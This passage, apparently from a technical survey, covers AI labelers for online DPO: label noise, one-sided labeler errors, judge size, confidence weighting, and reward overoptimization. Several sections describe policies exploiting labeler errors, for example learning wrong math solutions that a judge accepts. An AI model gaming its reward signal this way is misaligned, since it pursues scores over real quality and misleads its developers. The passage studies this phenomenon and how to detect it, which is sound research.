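| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

If a labeler randomly flips a fraction $e$ of its labels, the better response is still preferred on average as long as $e$ is below one half, but the preference is weaker. The log-odds of a weak preference are multiplied by about $1-2e$. Strong preferences shrink more, because the log-odds can never exceed $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is 1.39 when 20% of labels flip. Noise therefore makes it harder to tell a slightly better response from a much better one.

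Lowering $\beta$ can recover some of the margin, but it also magnifies every other error in the labels and doesn't recover the lost information. The number of pairs needed for the same signal is proportional to $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped. A labeler that flips 20% of labels therefore needs 2.8 times as many pairs as a perfect one. The multiple rises to 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

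Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss instead. If $\ell(a,b)$ is the DPO loss with $a$ as the winner, their version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - e\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. At an error rate of $e = 0.2$, the terms for the given label and the reversed label have weights of 1.33 and −0.33. At $e = 0.45$ the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so the loss varies widely from batch to batch. The developer also has to know $e$, and the formula assumes that $e$ is the same for every pair, although real labelers make more mistakes on close pairs.

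### Errors that lean one way

Two labelers that each get 20% of pairs wrong agree with people equally often, but they can affect the policy differently. If a labeler's errors are random, it still pushes the policy in the right direction on every kind of pair, though with a reduced margin. If it instead errs only when the worse answer sounds more confident, and always errs on those pairs, it pushes the policy in the wrong direction on that 20% of the data, and collecting ten times as much data only reinforces the error.

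Kim and colleagues give a formal version of this. If the labeler doesn't follow the true preferences, the policy converges to the labeler's preferences instead. For reward distillation, which trains the policy on score differences, they prove that the final error is at most

$$\max\big(\xi_n,\; R\,\eta^{K},\; \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\big)$$

The first term shrinks as the number of pairs per round, $n$, grows, and the second shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, $K$. The third is the reward model's error, which more pairs or rounds can't reduce. They note that online DPO has the same problem when its labeler's preferences don't match people's.

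Labelers' errors often lean one way. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether 3,740 solutions to 204 hard mathematics problems were correct. Half of the solutions were correct.

| Labeler | Accepts a wrong solution | Rejects a right solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 31% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 23% | 67% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 34% | 11% | 78% |
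| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 33% | 9% | 79% |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH (trained judge) | 25% | 11% | 82% |

Every labeler in the table except GPT-4.1 is more likely to accept a wrong solution than to reject a right one, and the reasoning models are at least three times as likely. Suppose that a policy trained with DPO solves half of its problems, and that each training pair consists of a solution DeepSeek-R1 accepts and one it rejects. If DeepSeek-R1's errors are independent, 64% of the pairs have a right winner and a wrong loser, and only 3% have the reverse. But in 23% of pairs both solutions are wrong, and these pairs train the policy to write wrong solutions that the labeler accepts. A labeler's error rate may therefore rise during training, as the policy learns to write more of the responses that the labeler overrates.

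### Larger and smaller judges

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of labeler quality directly by repeating online DPO on Reddit summaries with three sizes of PaLM 2 as the judge. The policy was always PaLM 2-XS, the smallest. The table gives the policy's win rate against four opponents, according to Gemini Pro.

| Judge | Starting model | Offline DPO on human labels | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
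| PaLM 2-XS | 82% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |

The policies trained with the smallest and largest judges differ by only 13 points when measured against the starting model, because nearly any preference training beats that model. Measured against offline DPO, they differ by 46 points. Moving from the S judge to the L judge helped much more than moving from XS to S, so there is no sign of a plateau over this range. Human raters gave the policy with the XS judge an average score of 3.41 out of 5, about the same as RLHF (3.38) and offline DPO (3.46), but well below the policy with the L judge (3.95).

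Even a judge smaller than the policy can improve it. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S with PaLM 2-XS as the judge. The trained policy beat its starting model 77% of the time and offline DPO 59% of the time, compared with 92% and 89% when PaLM 2-L was the judge. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller judge's success to judging being easier than writing, the same explanation they gave for self-rewarding.

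It isn't clear how far this extends to capable policies. Guo and colleagues note that they trained small models and that better responses are harder to tell apart. Oh and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-5 as judges and found no such trend, but their runs barely changed the policy. All three judges were also probably far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter policy, whereas two of the PaLM judges were no larger than PaLM 2-S.

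### Strong critics and weak demonstrations

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback has little to do with the feedback itself. Popular recipes fine-tuned a policy on answers from GPT-3.5 (the "teacher"), then used preference labels from GPT-4 (the "critic"). GPT-4 was the stronger model, so its labels could make up for GPT-3.5's mediocre answers, and fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers might work just as well.

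To test this, they trained several base models on the same set of user prompts in two ways:

- **Feedback.** They fine-tuned the model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model, and DPO trained on the result.
- **Demonstrations.** They fine-tuned the model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference training.

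Feedback from GPT-4 could raise the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat that feedback for every base model, and the same happened when Claude replaced GPT-4 as both the labeler and the source of the answers. Adding GPT-4 feedback after fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers gave no significant improvement. If this pattern holds in general, the gain from feedback depends on how much better the labeler is than the model that wrote the fine-tuning data, and a labeler that is no better adds nothing.

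Sharma and colleagues point out that comparing two answers can cost more than writing one, because the input is longer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, judging a pair of 500-token responses in both orders costs about 2.4 cents and writing one such response costs about 2.2 cents, so the labels save no money.

There are two reasons to doubt that the conclusion applies to online DPO. First, every preference pair in the experiment included an answer from the teacher. When the teacher is also the critic, it will tend to prefer its own answer, so DPO mostly teaches the policy to imitate the teacher, as fine-tuning already does. Second, the critic also served as the evaluator. *Preference Leakage* showed that a judge tends to favor models that learned from its own responses, and this bias would have helped the models fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers.

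The PaLM results show that a labeler doesn't need to be more capable than the policy, since PaLM 2-XS improved both a policy of its own size and the larger PaLM 2-S. Fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on the smaller model's answers would probably have made it worse, leaving the smaller model useful only as a judge. Guo and colleagues never fine-tuned a policy on PaLM 2-L's summaries, so their experiments can't show whether demonstrations from the best judge would have worked as well as its labels.

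Kim and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. With the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM as the labeler, three rounds of online DPO raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for offline DPO. Because the model was already tuned, weak fine-tuning data is less likely to explain the gain.

The objection still has support from DPO research. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, runs that paired fixed winners with fresh losers barely beat fine-tuning on the winners. Anyone who reports a gain from a strong labeler should therefore include a policy fine-tuned on that labeler's answers as a baseline. Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human labelers, who find comparing answers much easier than writing them.

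### When a higher benchmark score stops helping

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 also train better policies. They trained Tulu 3 8B with PPO against each of 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine general tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but the policies' averages leveled off near the DPO score for all the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2.

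That plateau may not carry over to DPO. PPO uses the size of each score, while standard DPO uses only the order, so a reward model that orders responses well but scales its scores badly could do well in DPO and badly in PPO. In another experiment, which depends only on order, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed model. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. Many developers choose the winner of a DPO pair the same way, so a higher benchmark score should give better winners in the first round. However, the PPO result suggests that better winners may not lead to a better policy.

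The plateau also held only when the reward model and the policy shared a lineage. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even when they were among the best on the benchmark. This requirement is surprisingly narrow, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in later training. A lineage effect would fit the finding by Melikidze and colleagues that labels from Skywork-Reward-V2, apparently the Llama version, degraded Tulu policies in DPO. But an older Skywork model did well as a labeler for the same policy in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, so the evidence for a lineage effect in DPO is mixed.

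Zhou and colleagues found that, on hard math problems, labelers that were more accurate on the Libra test consistently produced better policies. They sampled four solutions per problem from each of two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Seven labelers, ranging from scalar reward models to reasoning judges, marked the solutions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers then trained the models with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected solution. Labelers that didn't reason at length gave little improvement.

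With the best labeler, Libra-RM-32B-MATH, the 7-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points on the AIME 2024 competition, reaching 57.7%, and 4.1 points on AIME 2025, reaching 43.3%. The 8-billion-parameter policy gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, reaching 35.4%. These gains are small for a test with 30 problems per competition and 32 attempts per problem, where the standard error of a difference could be as large as 2.3 points. Many of the problems in the labeler test also came from these two competitions, which may strengthen the correlation. The policies trained on a single batch of pairs, so this wasn't online DPO.

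The labelers in this experiment ranged in accuracy from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 82%. Labelers that can check a proof are much more accurate than those that can't, and this difference affects the trained policy. A few more points of accuracy matter less on general tasks, where adequate reward models probably agree on most pairs.

### Training on the most confident labels

A weak labeler may still be reliable on the pairs where its preference is clear. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) builds on *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024), in which a small model learns from a few human labels and then labels the rest of the data for a larger policy.

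Afzali and colleagues turned models with 125 and 500 million parameters into scalar reward models by training them on 30% of a human-labeled dataset. The reward models then labeled the other 70%, and the gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair measured confidence. The researchers used DPO to train a larger policy on the most confident 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pairs. The table shows the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained policy's response above the response from the policy before DPO, averaged over harmlessness prompts, helpfulness prompts and both combined.

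| Labels used | OPT 1.3B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| All weak labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |

A small labeler's labels can in principle beat human ones, because a model fitted to many annotators can average out their individual mistakes. It is unclear whether that happened here, because the paper's figures for human labels are inconsistent. On the combined prompts, the human-labeled OPT policy scores 64.4% in one comparison and 71.5% in another that appears to use the same setup. For Qwen, the figures are 61.8% and 71.1%. The small labeler's most confident labels reached 67.7% with OPT and 71.3% with Qwen. Both scores are above the lower human-label figures, but compared with the higher ones, the OPT score is worse and the Qwen score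 is about the same. Each result also comes from a single run.

The measure may not be very sensitive to label quality. Afzali and colleagues also tested the original labeling method, which compares how much more probable each response became after the small model's own DPO training. With Qwen2.5 0.5B, those labels matched human ones on only 52.6% of the combined prompts. If the mismatches were random errors, they would shrink weak preferences about twentyfold. Yet a 14-billion-parameter policy trained on such labels scored 81.4%, compared with 78.8% for one trained on human labels. Either the labels were much better than their agreement with human labels suggests, or the score rises after DPO on almost any labels.

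Confidence filtering also needs a threshold, and the best one varied between datasets. Afzali and colleagues therefore prefer to keep every pair and multiply its loss by

$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$$

$s_w$ and $s_l$ are the labeler's scores for the winner and the loser. If the labeler's probabilities are accurate, its chance of being wrong on a pair is $e = 1 - \sigma(s_w - s_l)$, so the weight $C$ equals $1-2e$, the factor by which random errors shrink a weak preference. A pair with a score gap of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.10, and one with a gap of 2 gets 0.76. For the Qwen policy on the combined prompts, weighting reached 75.2%, compared with 71.3% for keeping the top 30%.

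The robust loss helped only with these weights. Afzali and colleagues set the assumed error rate $e$ to 0.1 and averaged the scores over three datasets. With weighted labels, the robust loss raised the average from 60.3% to 62.7% for a 13-billion-parameter OPT policy and from 75.6% to 77.3% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy. With unweighted labels from the original method, it lowered the averages by 2.4 and 0.2 points, possibly because the assumed error rate was far too low for those labels.

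None of these experiments sampled new responses during training. In online DPO, fewer pairs would have a wide score gap. A developer could sample more responses per prompt to find wider gaps, but the labeler can also be wrong about these pairs, for example when it favors long or confident-sounding answers. Filtering by confidence therefore reduces random errors but can leave a larger share of systematic ones.

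### Overoptimization

Training hard against an imperfect labeler eventually makes responses worse while the labeler's scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labeled pairs, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies trained against the smaller models. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the gold score followed two simple curves:

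$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods, but both curves rise, peak and then fall. For picking the best of $n$ responses, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\gamma)$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, real quality peaks at $d = 5$ and returns to its starting level at $d = 10$. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak, so a better labeler allows more optimization before quality declines.

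Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Quality often peaked during the first pass over the data and then declined. Because the datasets were fixed, the decline came from overfitting to a set of labels. In online DPO, the policy can also learn to produce responses that the labeler overrates.

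Random errors in a labeler's scores aren't enough to make true quality decline. Suppose a score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Half of any gain in the score is then a gain in true quality, however far training goes. For true quality to fall, the errors have to favor something that training can push to an extreme, such as length.

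Newer results suggest that online DPO with a frozen reference model can run for several rounds before this happens. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy to summarize, with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the labeler and GPT-5-mini as the evaluator. Offline DPO leveled off early and then got worse, while online DPO improved over five rounds. On chat, they compared online DPO with REBEL, a method that trains on score differences and makes the latest policy the reference model in every round. If each round reached its optimum, the policy after $K$ rounds would be proportional to

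$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. As $K$ grows, the policy collapses onto the single response with the highest score. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Round | Online DPO, frozen reference | REBEL, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 43.8% |
| 4 | – | 43.6% |
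| 5 | – | 42.9% |

REBEL's decline after the third round matches the theory, but it is under one point, and the standard error of each figure is around 1.7 points because AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. The online DPO run stopped after three rounds.

### Signs that a loop has reached its labeler's limit

A loop can also stop improving because the labeler can no longer tell the policy's responses apart. Suppose the labeler's error and the quality of the policy's responses to a prompt both have a standard deviation of 1. The labeler then picks the better of two responses 75% of the time. If training makes the responses more alike while the labeler's error stays the same, its accuracy falls to 65% when the standard deviation of quality is 0.5, and to 58% when it is 0.25. At 0.25, reaching the same statistical signal would take about ten times as many pairs as at the start.

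Tracking the labeler's own win rate alongside that of an independent evaluator helps to distinguish the possible causes:

| Win rate according to the labeler | Win rate according to an independent evaluator | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The labeler is still useful |
| Rising | Flat or falling | The policy is exploiting the labeler's errors |
| Flat | Flat | The labeler can't separate the responses, or $\beta$ is holding the policy in place |

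With a frozen reference model, the DPO loss reaches its minimum at a finite distance from the starting point, so a policy can stop improving even with a perfect labeler. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further. If the labeler's scores then rise again but the independent evaluator's scores don't, the labeler was limiting the gains.

Two other signs are easy to check. If a labeler changes its verdict more often than in earlier rounds when the responses swap places, the responses in each pair are probably closer in quality. If two labelers from different families agreed on 80% of pairs in the first round and now agree on 60%, at least one of them is now often wrong.

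The most direct way to test whether the labeler is limiting the gains is to change it for one round. The developer labels one batch of pairs with both the usual labeler and a much better one, then trains a copy of the current policy on each set of labels. If only the copy with the better labels improves, according to people or an evaluator unrelated to both labelers, the usual labeler was holding the policy back. If neither copy improves, a better labeler would probably be a waste of money.
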